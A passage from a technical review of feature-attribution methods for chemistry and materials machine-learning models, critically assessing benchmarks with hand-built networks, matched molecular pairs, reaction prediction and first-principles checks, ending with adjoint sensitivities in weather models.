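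To test whether the networks had learned the correct rules, McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules at the atoms that the maps had wrongly highlighted. One molecule contained a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of being active. They changed the highlighted atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still had all three fragments, but the probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution AUC, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules.

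This is strong evidence that the networks used shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the maps were right, because a map can misrepresent how a network works even when the network does use a shortcut. Showing that low attribution scores reveal shortcuts would also require searching just as thoroughly for failures on the rules with high scores.

In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) ran a similar test on models that take a list of a molecule's fragments as input. These models could also perform well without learning the correct rule. When they added inactive molecules with matching fragments to the data, the attributions missed fewer important fragments. The attributions also marked some unimportant fragments as important, largely because certain fragments tend to occur together in real molecules.

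### Why hand-set weights are needed

A trained network can get a perfect test score without using the intended rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell two images apart, which it learned to do perfectly. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the edge, and the other had a circle in each of these places. The network was still always right when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones.

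If the answer key for these images listed both objects, a map that correctly showed the network relying only on the edge object would score lower than a map that wrongly highlighted both. Better data can rule out particular shortcuts, as McCloskey and colleagues tried to do by balancing their dataset, but no finite set of examples rules out every alternative.

Setting the weights by hand removes this ambiguity, because the correct explanation then describes what the network computes. If a map highlights an atom that the network does not need, a hidden shortcut cannot be the reason. However, a hand-built network may behave unlike any trained one.

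The main network in *AttributionLab* counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and ignores a dark grey background. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test when the baseline was that exact grey, but failed with the usual black baseline, which differs from the grey by only 20 steps out of 255 in each colour channel.

In another version, the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar inputs. A deletion test then ranked the attribution methods less reliably, and the rank correlation between its order and the true order fell from 0.61 to 0.47. For a test that inserts pixels instead, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02. These results support the objection that deleting words from a crystal description may measure the model's reaction to strange text.

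### Accurate models and consistent explanations

Hartog and colleagues, including Tetko, had found that explanations of mutagenicity models were inconsistent. Khasanova and Tetko (2026) suspected that the cause was insufficiently accurate models rather than the attribution methods. They used a known rule to investigate this in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*.

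Their model reads SMILES strings one character at a time. A pretrained transformer turns the characters into vectors, and a convolutional network with filters 1 to 20 tokens wide makes the prediction from them. They used a pattern-matching program to find the functional groups in 7,255 molecules and trained the model to predict which groups each molecule contains. Its ROC-AUC (the "model AUC" above) was 1.0 on the test molecules.

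They compared five attribution methods: integrated gradients, occlusion, GradCAM, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline and carries the differences back to the input. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the baseline. They then trained the same kind of model on results from the Ames mutagenicity test, where it reached 0.85, close to the best published results. The table gives the average cosine distance from integrated gradients, for molecules that have the functional group or are mutagenic.

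| Method | Functional groups (ROC-AUC 1.0) | Mutagenicity (ROC-AUC 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0026 | 0.0007 |
| Occlusion | 0.0298 | 0.0174 |
| GradCAM | 0.3320 | 0.1761 |

In pictures of individual molecules, the methods highlighted the right atoms. For the mutagenicity model, all five highlighted the epoxide, a reactive three-membered ring, in one mutagenic molecule, though GradCAM also highlighted many neighbouring atoms.

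Khasanova and Tetko then made the mutagenicity model worse on purpose. They flipped 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 40% or 50% of the training labels, retrained the model and compared the maps again. Agreement weakened gradually, then fell sharply when the ROC-AUC dropped to about 0.65, which they call an "explainability cliff". On a second property, whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, the decline was less abrupt. They conclude that disagreement between methods comes mainly from unreliable models and not from the methods.

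### How much the agreement proves

Much of the agreement was built in. GradientSHAP with a zero baseline is integrated gradients with some noise added, so a distance of 0.0001 is like measuring the same thing twice. DeepLIFT is also closely related. Consider a single unit $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + c)$ with a zero baseline, and let $z = w \cdot x$. Integrated gradients give input $i$ the score

$$w_i x_i \int_0^1 \sigma'(c + \alpha z)\, d\alpha = w_i x_i \, \frac{\sigma(c + z) - \sigma(c)}{z}.$$

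DeepLIFT's basic rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, then multiplies by $w_i x_i$, which gives the same expression. The two methods can differ only when a model combines units in several layers.

The label-noise experiment confirms that one can infer little about the model from this kind of agreement. With half the labels flipped at random, the training data contain no information about which molecules are mutagenic, yet integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT stayed highly consistent with each other at this and every other noise level. The weaker agreement that Khasanova and Tetko describe occurred in comparisons involving occlusion or GradCAM.

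The distances are also hard to interpret because each map was rescaled before the comparison so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. Suppose a molecule has 20 tokens, and one map scores the first token 1, the second −1 and the rest 0. Another map swaps the first two scores. The maps are exact opposites, with a cosine distance of 2, the largest possible. After rescaling, the 18 zeros become 0.5 in both maps, and the distance is only 0.18, about the same as between GradCAM and integrated gradients on the mutagenicity model. GradCAM's distance of 0.33 on functional groups is larger than the 0.25 expected from unrelated random scores between 0 and 1. A better reference would be the distance after shuffling each map's scores among the tokens of the same molecule.

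Even perfect agreement would not make the maps correct. Khasanova and Tetko knew which atoms formed each functional group and could have checked the maps against them, but they support the claim of correctness with pictures instead of a score like the attribution AUC. The pictures also show different numbers from the ones used to calculate the distances. Each token has 64 scores, one for each coordinate of its vector. For the distances they averaged these scores, so positive and negative values cancel, but for the pictures they added up the absolute values. A token with large scores of both signs could therefore stand out in a picture but have an average near zero.

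Khasanova and Tetko describe carrying attributions back through the convolutional and later layers, but do not mention the transformer's attention layers. If they stopped at the transformer's output, each score belongs to a vector that already mixes information from the whole string, not to any one character.

The agreement with occlusion is more informative, because occlusion compares two actual predictions. It was close for both accurate models and worsened as the labels became noisier. This may be because a network that memorizes random labels depends on complicated combinations of tokens, and different methods divide the credit for combinations differently even when each is calculated correctly. The weaker agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations became unreliable.

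The figures give only limited support to the claim that accuracy produces agreement. Every distance in the table is no larger for the model with a ROC-AUC of 0.85 than for the perfect model. These are different tasks, so the noise series is the fairer comparison, but its seven noise levels are few for locating a sharp drop. At a ROC-AUC of 0.66, close to the drop, all five methods still found the epoxide in the example molecule, although the scores were weaker and spread to an extra carbon.

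The cliff does not explain the earlier inconsistencies either. Hartog and colleagues reported a ROC-AUC of at least 0.77 for their best model, well above 0.65. They also found that a molecule's scores change when it is written as a different SMILES string, whereas Khasanova and Tetko converted each molecule to a single standard string.

### Fourteen hand-built networks for molecules

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 graph networks by hand, each of which detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. Each atom starts with a vector that records its element and its number of hydrogens. In every layer, atom $i$ passes a message to each neighbour $j$:

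$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^T W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^T W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^T W_e).$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the two atoms, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Because of this multiplication, an entry of the message is zero unless the sender, the receiver and the bond all meet that entry's conditions. The receiving atom sums its messages and adds a negative bias, so the output is positive only when the sum is large enough. With a bias of −3, for instance, four messages of 1 give an output of 1, and three give 0.

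The network for the formyl group, a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, needs only one layer. It checks whether a carbon with one hydrogen has a double bond to an oxygen and whether one has a single bond to another atom. The final step looks for a carbon with both bonds. The network for the largest motif has seven layers.

Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on up to five million molecules that contained the motif and more than five million that did not, including many chosen because they resembled it. The networks made no mistakes. None of the motifs contains a ring, because standard networks of this type cannot reliably detect particular rings.

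Each network has two versions that differ only in the final step. One takes the maximum over all atoms. The other uses a formula that works like a logical "or" and gives exactly 1 or 0 for real molecules. The table shows the average attribution AUC over the 14 motifs.

| Method | Maximum | Logical "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
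| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Both versions make the same decision about every molecule, but the plain gradient worked very well for the version that ends in a maximum and was useless for the one that ends in an "or". The "or" version is saturated, so its gradient is zero for every atom. In the maximum version, the gradient reaches only one copy of the motif, so the map misses the others when a molecule has several.

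Three methods designed for graphs did less well. SubgraphX, which searches for an important group of connected atoms, scored about 0.9. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which learn which parts of the graph matter, scored about 0.5 on every motif except the formyl group. PGExplainer failed partly because it relies on the atoms' vectors in the last layer, most of which are zero in these networks. Trained networks may not have this problem, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their results to rank methods.

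### When integrated gradients credit the wrong atoms

Integrated gradients were nearly perfect on the "or" networks, and the weights show what caused the exceptions. For one motif, which ends in a nitrogen with two ethyl groups, 173 of 1,137 molecules had an atom outside the motif that scored as high as one inside it.

In one of these molecules, the nitrogen also carries a methyl group, which is not part of the motif. The network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and four attached carbons, so it finds the motif whether the methyl group is there or not. But integrated gradients scale the whole molecule by a factor α that rises from 0 to 1. Each message is a product of three factors, all equal to α, so the circuit for four carbons computes

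$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

The circuit's output is zero until α reaches about 0.91. After that, slightly increasing the methyl carbon's features raises the circuit's output and, near the end of the path, also the network's output. The methyl carbon's gradient is therefore positive there, which gives it a higher score than some atoms in the motif.

The calculation is correct, since the network does respond to the methyl carbon at those points on the path. But an input with 97% of every atom is not a molecule. The map is wrong about which atoms the network needs to recognize the motif.

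Matuszek and colleagues then designed a network to make this problem worse. It detects the formyl group in six layers instead of one. The first layer marks suitable carbons and oxygens, and also marks every atom bonded to another atom. Each of the next four layers keeps an atom's carbon or oxygen mark only if the atom has a marked neighbour. Every bonded atom has one, so these layers change nothing for a real molecule. The last layer looks for a marked carbon with a double bond to a marked oxygen.

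In a test on a million molecules, the new network detected the formyl group as reliably as the original. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules for the original network, but in only 7.6% of molecules for the new one. The ranking gets worse because, while α is below 1, every extra layer multiplies in contributions from neighbouring atoms, which moves credit from the formyl group to the rest of the molecule.

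The average attribution AUC was still 0.97. In a molecule with three motif atoms and 20 others, this means that about two of the 60 pairs of a motif atom and another atom are in the wrong order. That could be enough to make a chemist include an irrelevant atom in the explanation.

Two networks that compute the same function for every possible input always get the same integrated gradients. The two networks compared here agree on real molecules but differ at points between the molecules and the baseline, where no chemical test can compare them. Training does not control what a network does at those points either. Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how often trained networks assign credit to the wrong tokens in this way.

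### Reinterpreting the trained networks

Matuszek and colleagues also set the weights of a more conventional type of graph network to detect molecules that contain both a carbonyl and a fluorine bonded to another atom. The network made no mistakes on about a million molecules, but no attribution method explained it well. The plain gradient had the highest average attribution AUC, 0.79, and ranked the atoms perfectly in three of 9,999 molecules. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 and never ranked the atoms perfectly.

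This network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, which is also the baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the carbonyl oxygen always scores zero, even though the output depends on it. The atom next to the fluorine also scores too low. It matters only because it receives the fluorine's message, and its own features add nothing to the output.

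The hand-built network got an attribution AUC of 0.71 without any shortcut, so a score in this range does not by itself show that a trained network has learned the wrong rule. McCloskey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.77 and 0.61 for trained networks on almost the same rule, "fluoride and carbonyl". The molecules and answer keys differed somewhat, but the altered molecules are clearly the better evidence for shortcuts.

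### From motifs to continuous properties

Motif rules are simpler than most physical properties. An atom is either in the motif or not, and the attribution AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An explanation of a band gap or a solubility also needs scores with the right signs and relative sizes.

The hand-built molecular networks also have an unusually good baseline. An atom whose features are all zero cannot send or receive messages, so setting its features to zero is the same as removing it. Replacing a token with padding in a crystal description, or with a zero vector in a SMILES model, is not exactly equivalent to removing it. None of the hand-built tests described here covers a transformer that reads text.

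For a continuous property, researchers can use a formula that adds up a known contribution from each atom. The Crippen model does this for logP, which measures how much more of a substance dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. It sorts atoms into about 100 types according to their immediate neighbours and gives each type a fixed value. An earlier benchmark treated these values as the correct explanation for networks trained on measured solubility. The 2021 paper *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* objects that solubility is a more complex property, so a correct explanation of it need not match the logP values.

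Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, avoided this mismatch by training models on the Crippen values themselves. Their main model was a random forest that takes a list of molecular fragments as input. To score an atom, they removed every fragment that contains it and recorded the change in the prediction. They compared the scores with the true contributions by cosine similarity.

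The average similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.32 for a map that gives every atom an equal share of the predicted logP. Part of the shortfall came from the scoring method, which removes several atoms' worth of fragments and assigns the whole effect to one atom. When Rasmussen and colleagues adjusted the answer key for this, the similarity rose to 0.75, and that of the equal-share map rose to 0.61. With either key, the model's maps scored about a third of the way from the equal-share map to a perfect one. A graph network, scored by removing one atom at a time, reached 0.47 on the unadjusted key.

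Accurate predictions were a poor sign of accurate maps. Across the test molecules, the correlation between prediction error and similarity to the adjusted key was only −0.11. For one molecule, the random forest predicted logP to within 0.01, but its map's similarity to the key was −0.33. The model gave the carbons in one ring a negative contribution, which became positive when the researchers removed a proton from a neighbouring ring. It had learned an interaction between the rings, although the Crippen formula only adds up the atoms' contributions. A random forest is a different kind of model from the one Khasanova and Tetko used, but the result is a clear reason not to trust the map of a single molecule just because the prediction is good.

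Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, apply the same idea to climate. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and defined the regional climate as

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is piecewise linear with $C_i(0) = 0$, so with a baseline of zero the correct score for point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. They generated so many maps because these scores are a fair standard for judging explanations of the trained network only if the network is almost identical to $F$, and they note that some difference always remains. Networks for measured material properties, such as the band-gap networks of Wang and colleagues, are often trained on far fewer examples.

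Additive formulas also leave out the hardest cases, which are those where inputs interact. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion give the same map for an additive formula when they share a baseline, so any disagreement between the maps comes from the trained network or from approximations in the calculation. When inputs interact, as in the pipe example, even which map is correct is open to dispute. Anyone designing a benchmark for ionic conduction would first have to decide whether the correct map highlights only the hardest hop or the whole route.

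## Attributions checked with new molecules and first-principles calculations

The correct attributions for a measured property are unknown, but an attribution can still imply expectations that can be tested. If a map assigns a fluorine atom almost no importance, replacing the fluorine should barely change the prediction. If the attributions suggest that a model uses some feature as a stand-in for platinum, the model should make errors on certain compounds without platinum. Several studies have tested such expectations on new cases. Testing a claim about nature requires a measurement or a first-principles calculation, which derives the property from quantum mechanics instead of from examples.

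### Choosing between two products of a reaction

The Molecular Transformer treats reaction prediction as translation. It reads the SMILES strings of the starting materials and reagents and writes the string of the most likely product. On reactions from US patents, its top prediction is correct about 90% of the time. In *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021) investigated whether the model makes correct predictions for chemical reasons.

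Explaining a single product would not help much, because the model has to copy nearly every atom of the starting materials into its answer. Even a distant carbon that plays no part in the reaction would matter. They therefore picked reactions with two plausible products, A and B, and explained the difference in probability:

$$f(x) = P(A \mid x) - P(B \mid x).$$

Contributions from atoms that both products need in the same way should largely cancel, leaving the parts of the input that favour one product over the other. They computed attributions with integrated gradients, using a baseline that replaces every token with a full stop, the SMILES symbol that separates molecules. They added up the scores within each ring, side branch and reagent, so nobody had to interpret a parenthesis or a ring digit alone. A group counted as important if it scored well above what it would get if $f(x)$ were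 split evenly among the tokens.

One of their reactions was epoxidation, which adds an oxygen atom across a carbon–carbon double bond. If a molecule has two double bonds, the one with more carbon groups attached usually reacts first because it is richer in electrons. In their example the model gave the correct product a probability of 0.43, only 0.025 more than the alternative, and the two methyl groups that cause the preference had clearly positive scores. The model also correctly predicted two more reactions from the literature, one of them with a reagent that appears only 14 times in the training data.

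Kovács and colleagues conclude that the model is right for the right reason here, but the evidence is rather weak. Splitting 0.025 evenly over 25 tokens gives 0.001 each, so almost any group with a positive score would count as important. The team also found the scores on the rest of the molecule hard to interpret. Two more correct predictions could also have other explanations. A more direct test would be to move the methyl groups to the other double bond and see whether the predicted product changes.

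They did run a test of this kind on Friedel–Crafts acylation, which attaches a carbon chain to a benzene ring through a carbonyl. A group already on the ring often directs the new chain either to the para position, directly opposite, or to the meta position, two atoms away. Fluorine directs it to para, and the model correctly predicted this. But the fluorine had a low score and the reagent a much higher one, which suggested that the fluorine had little effect on the prediction. When they replaced the fluorine with groups that direct to meta, the model still predicted para. In one case the new group, an amide, had a negative score, so it did shift the prediction towards meta, but not by enough to change the predicted product.

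The replacements, not the low score, are what show that the model had not learned the rule.

The cause seems to be the training data, where para products are so common that a model could get 98% of these reactions right by always predicting para. To check, Kovács and colleagues trained new models on artificial reactions and tested them on equal numbers of para and meta cases. Models trained on a balanced set soon predicted both products equally often. Models trained on nine para reactions for every meta one were biased towards para, though less so after longer training. At 100 to 1, close to the ratio in the patents, the models never learned to predict a meta product.

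The para prediction is wrong for the altered molecules, but the right answer for some of them may be no reaction rather than a meta product, because strongly meta-directing groups usually make the ring too unreactive for this reaction. That would also help to explain why the patents contain so few meta products.

The researchers had no saliency map to test for a third reaction, the Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules into a six-membered ring. The model gave both plausible products a probability of zero, so there was no difference to explain. They looked instead for the training reactions with the most similar internal vectors. The closest was an erroneous entry, and the next two formed carbon–carbon bonds by a different mechanism. A search of the whole dataset found only seven Diels–Alder reactions.

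### Accuracy on a less biased split

The same study found that many test reactions closely resembled reactions in the training set. It compared their products by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in either. After a random split into halves, 57% of test reactions had a product with a similarity above 0.6 to some training product, and 93% had one above 0.4. The table shows the accuracy of the Molecular Transformer and of WLDN5, a graph network, when the test set excludes products this similar to training products.

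| Similarity allowed between test and training products | Molecular Transformer | WLDN5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any (random split) | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Below 0.6 | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Below 0.4 | 74.6% | 69.3% |

Both models lost about 16 percentage points, so the problem is not specific to models that read SMILES. Some of the drop may come from the new test sets containing more rare types of reaction, rather than from the removal of near-twins. The drop also does not measure the para bias, which is a separate flaw.

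In *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller drop with a similar model and a different database. Accuracy was 65% on a random split, 58% when each document's reactions were kept on one side of the split, and 55% when each author's reactions were. They also trained a model on patents up to 1996, which included one example of the then-new Buchwald–Hartwig reaction. It predicted 5.2% of later examples correctly, while models that had seen many examples exceeded 60%. This supports the idea that the Diels–Alder failure came from a lack of data.

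### Matched molecular pairs

A few hand-picked replacements can expose a flaw, but they can't show how often attributions are right. Matched molecular pairs can be used to measure this. The two molecules in a pair are identical except for one small, well-defined part, such as a bromine atom in place of an iodine atom. *When machine learning models learn chemistry I* (Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduces WISP, a workflow that finds such pairs in a dataset and uses them to grade attributions.

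Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the atoms that differ between the two molecules, $a_i$ the attribution of atom $i$, and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ the predictions. WISP compares

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}} = \sum_{i \in V_1} a_i - \sum_{i \in V_2} a_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta_{\text{pred}} = \hat y_1 - \hat y_2.$$

It also sums the attributions over each molecule and compares the difference in these sums between paired molecules with the measured change. Because it rescales the attributions within each dataset, the comparison covers only the sign of the changes and their correlation across pairs.

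Its main attribution method is the replacement variant of occlusion, applied to atoms. It replaces each atom with up to 12 elements in turn and discards any impossible molecules. The method works with any model whose input can be generated from a SMILES string. The other two methods are SHAP and RDKit's version of the fragment removal that Rasmussen and colleagues used.

Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *When machine learning models learn chemistry II*, give the example of a pair of molecules from a dataset of drugs that block Factor Xa, an enzyme in blood clotting. Their pKi, a logarithmic scale of how tightly a molecule binds, was measured at 8.50 for the molecule with bromine and 7.64 for the one with iodine. This difference of 0.86 means that the bromine molecule binds about seven times as tightly. The model predicted 8.12 and 7.63, a difference of 0.49. In the maps, the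 bromine had a positive score and the iodine a neutral one, so the attributed change had the same sign as both the predicted and the measured change.

The table gives squared correlations across all the pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Property | Model | Attribution method | Differing atoms vs predicted change (training) | Whole molecule vs measured change (training) | Whole molecule vs measured change (test) |
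|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crippen logP (calculated) | Graph network | Atom replacement | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Solubility | Graph network | Atom replacement | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Measured logP | Graph network | Atom replacement | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Measured logP | Support vector regression | Atom replacement | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Factor Xa binding | Random forest | Atom replacement | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
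| Factor Xa binding | Random forest | RDKit | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Factor Xa binding | Random forest | SHAP | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Mutagenicity | Random forest | Atom replacement | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Mutagenicity | Random forest | RDKit | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

For Factor Xa, the attributions matched the measurements very well on the training molecules but hardly at all on new ones. A random forest can nearly reproduce its training values, so its attributions can follow those values even if the model has learned no general rule. Both molecules in the bromine–iodine example were training molecules, so the example is much weaker evidence than it first appears.

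The choice of attribution method made little difference to this result. In 72% to 80% of the test pairs, the attributed change on the differing atoms still had the same sign as the predicted change. The maps therefore reflected the model's behavior to some extent, and most of the problem probably came from the model's predictions of the effects of small structural changes.

For the support vector regression model of measured logP, whole-molecule attributions had a squared correlation of 0.96 with the predicted changes on the test set, but attributions on the differing atoms alone had one of only 0.45. Much of the change had been attributed to atoms that were the same in both molecules. The graph network model of measured logP was more accurate, and its attributions on the shared atoms varied much less.

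Janssen and colleagues conclude that explaining new molecules requires an accurate model, and that a large drop between training and test pairs is a warning about the model. That seems right when comparing models, but Rasmussen and colleagues found that an accurate prediction for a particular molecule doesn't guarantee a good map for it.

Some change in the shared atoms' attributions is legitimate, because an atom's contribution depends on its neighbours. A carbonyl, for example, contributes +0.11 next to an aromatic ring and −0.15 in a chain. For this reason, when Janssen and colleagues used the true Crippen contributions as the attributions, the squared correlation for the differing atoms was 0.93 instead of 1. The extreme results in the table also need some caution. The solubility test set had only 44 pairs, and mutagenicity is a yes-or-no result, so the measured change can only be −1,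 0 or 1, which limits the correlation that any continuous score could reach.

In *MolLedger*, Ji (2026) applied integrated gradients, LIME, GradCAM and WISP's atom replacement to one graph network that predicts drug properties. For each pair of molecules with a shared core, Ji calculated the share of the attributed change that fell on that core. This leakage was high for all four methods on most properties. In one pair, replacing an oily sulphur-containing ring with a nitrile group made the molecule more soluble. GradCAM gave both groups negative scores, while integrated gradients and LIME gave both positive scores. Only atom replacement gave the ring a negative score and the nitrile a positive one.

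Ji takes these contradictions as proof that such methods are unreliable, but the signs alone do not establish this. If the ring scored 0.1 and the nitrile 0.5, both scores would be positive and the attributed change would still be +0.4, in the right direction. The leakage is better evidence, although Ji notes that part of it may reflect real interactions between the core and the new group. Ji's own model had less leakage on most properties and agreed better with chemical expectations, but some of that agreement came from training that rewarded atom scores for following known chemical values.

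### Swapping atoms in an alloy

The same approach works for solids, where a first-principles calculation can replace a measurement. Tenorio and Chapman (2026), in *Validating Graph Neural Network Feature Attribution Through Local Perturbations*, studied alloys of cobalt, molybdenum, iron, nickel and copper. Their graph network predicts the energy difference between an alloy and the simpler phases it could separate into, and is designed to score each atom as part of the prediction. They swapped a high-scoring cobalt atom with a low-scoring iron atom elsewhere in the alloy and ran the network again.

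The scores changed most at the two swapped sites, and the change faded within two or three shells of neighbours. Tenorio and Chapman regard this as confirmation that the scores capture local chemistry. However, the high score simply moved with the cobalt, and any network that passes messages between neighbouring atoms should show the same fading, even untrained. Repeating the swap in a network with random weights would have shown how much of the pattern came from training.

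The energies are more informative. Density functional theory gave 0.197 electronvolts per atom before the swap and 0.198 after it, while the network's prediction fell from 0.208 to 0.186. In a second alloy, where cobalt and molybdenum were swapped, the calculated energy stayed at −0.707 and the prediction rose by 0.014. The fall of 0.022 in the first alloy is almost three times the network's average test error of 0.0077 and in the wrong direction, although the study describes the predictions as only marginally affected. The network's response to local arrangement, which the scores were supposed to explain, was wrong in this case.

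### An audit of spin Hall conductivity models

Spin Hall conductivity measures how strongly an electric current in a material drives a sideways flow of electron spin. It depends on spin–orbit coupling, the interaction between an electron's spin and its motion, and on details of the electronic states. In *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*, Mahshook and Banerjee (2026) trained a random forest to predict this conductivity from a material's chemical formula, using a dataset of calculated values for 7,513 compositions. The model's input is 211 numbers derived from the formula, such as the fraction of each element and the share of valence electrons in each type of orbital. Its average error was 114.5 (ħ/e)(S/cm), slightly below the 118.7 reported for a graph network that also uses the crystal structure.

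SHAP gave high rankings to the numbers of p, d and f electrons, rough estimates of orbital energies, and the presence of heavy elements such as platinum, bismuth, osmium and iridium. Mahshook and Banerjee consider the heavy elements a plausible physical cause, because spin–orbit coupling grows steeply with atomic number. They judge the share of p electrons to be partly a statistical correlate. They had included it to represent orbital mixing, but platinum compounds dominate the high end of the training data, and the model used the feature partly as a marker for platinum.

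Their evidence is that the feature raised predictions much more in platinum compounds than in compounds of other heavy elements. Shuffling its values among the platinum compounds reduced the slope of the prediction against the feature from 3.7 to 0.53 on the transformed scale used for training. A second type of model, a Gaussian process, showed the same dependence. This is a partial version of the identical-inputs problem.

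If this diagnosis is right, the model should underestimate the conductivity of highly conductive compounds that contain no platinum. The table compares the model's predictions with new first-principles calculations.

| Compound | Model | First-principles peak |
|---|---|---|
| VPt₈ | 1,452 | 1,393 |
| BiPt | 814 | 1,229 |
| LiIr | 1,141 | 1,826 |
| HgOsPb₂ | 717 | 2,703 |
| HfC | 695 | 120 |
| K₂Pb₂O₃ | 11 | 84.6 |

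HgOsPb₂ fits the expectation best. It contains no platinum, its calculated conductivity is almost four times the prediction, and the electronic states responsible come mainly from osmium. The compound is probably hard to make, so a laboratory test is unlikely.

The other results weaken the platinum explanation. Mahshook and Banerjee count the BiPt prediction as accurate, but they compare it with the calculated value of 883 near the Fermi level (roughly, the energy of the most energetic electrons). The model was trained on peak values, and its prediction was 34% below the peak for BiPt and 38% below it for LiIr, which has no platinum. Their comparison with published values also includes V₃Pt, where the model predicted 132 and the published value is 440, and platinum-free Ta₃Sn, where it predicted 903 and the published value is 620. A model trained mostly on low values tends to underestimate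 the rare high ones regardless of composition. The HgOsPb₂ result therefore confirms that the expected error occurs, but not that the p-electron feature causes it.

They also tested whether the bias matters for finding new materials. Raising the predictions for platinum-free compounds of heavy elements by 20% brought two more of the 25 test compounds with conductivities above 1,000 into the top 150. The correction did not help at other thresholds, and they had tuned it on the same test set, so they present the gain only as a sign of a weak effect.

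HfC revealed a different kind of error. The model predicted 695, the training value was 3.62, and the new calculation gave 120. The model was therefore wrong by a factor of nearly six, and the training value was probably wrong by a factor of about 30. The evidence is only one calculation against another, and twofold disagreements are not unusual (two earlier calculations for W₃Ta gave 1,011 and 2,250), but a thirtyfold one is much harder to explain without a mistake. The gap between the prediction and the training value exposed the error, and anyone could have noticed that gap without SHAP.

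The audit applies SHAP to a random forest trained on numerical descriptors, so its scores don't show which tokens a language model would use to predict the same property. But the same checking procedure can be used on a language model. If researchers suspected that a model trained on crystal descriptions used a structural word as a sign of platinum, they could choose platinum-free compounds whose descriptions contain the word, record the model's predictions, and then calculate the conductivities.

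### Wrong maps and wrong models

A disappointing result in any of these tests can mean that the map misdescribes the model, or that it correctly describes a model that has learned the wrong thing. The Friedel–Crafts map described its model correctly, because the model did ignore the fluorine. The hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues were correct, but some of the maps made from them were wrong. Researchers need another attribution method if the map is wrong, but better data or a different model if the model is wrong.

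A fault in the map is easy to mistake for a fault in the model. Janssen and colleagues also applied WISP to a model of reaction yields, using 46 matched pairs. When a methyl ester replaced a nitrile, the attributions did not follow the change in predicted yield as they did for other pairs. Janssen and colleagues infer that the model had missed the chemistry of this replacement, but a mismatch between the attributions and the model's own predictions is a fault in the map. For the RDKit method, they also identify a technical cause. Those atoms scored low because few of the fragments in the model's input covered them. Comparing the predictions with the measured yields would test whether the model had missed the chemistry.

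Suppose a map attributes a one-unit fall in solubility to some replacement. If the model predicts that fall but an experiment shows no change, the model is wrong and the map has helped to show why. If neither the model nor the experiment shows a change, the map is wrong. The worst case is a measured fall that the model does not predict. The map then misrepresents the model, which is itself wrong about the molecule, but anyone who compared attributions only with measurements would mistake the map for chemical insight. The comparison with the model's own predictions therefore has to come first.

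## Saliency compared with the sensitivities of physical weather and climate models

Weather forecasters can check a saliency map against a physical model, which is rarely possible for materials. The gradient of a forecast with respect to the initial state of the atmosphere is a physical quantity, and meteorologists have computed it with physical models for decades. They use it to find where a small error in today's winds or humidity would harm a forecast most, for example when deciding where to send a research aircraft. A neural network that has learned how the atmosphere works should have a similar gradient. Small changes to the network's input are also physically possible, unlike small changes to a character's embedding.

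### What an adjoint model computes

A physical weather model applies the equations of motion and heat to the current state of the atmosphere in many short steps. Its adjoint model goes through the same steps in reverse and calculates how much a chosen feature of the forecast depends on each number in the initial state. Meteorologists call the result an adjoint sensitivity.

Suppose a toy model makes a forecast by squaring a number twice. Starting from 3, it gives 9 and then 81. The slope of x² is 2x, so the first step multiplies a small change by 6 and the second multiplies it by 18. The adjoint starts at the end and multiplies the slopes, giving 18 × 6 = 108. Raising the starting value by 0.01 should raise the forecast by about 1.08, and the true increase is 1.085.

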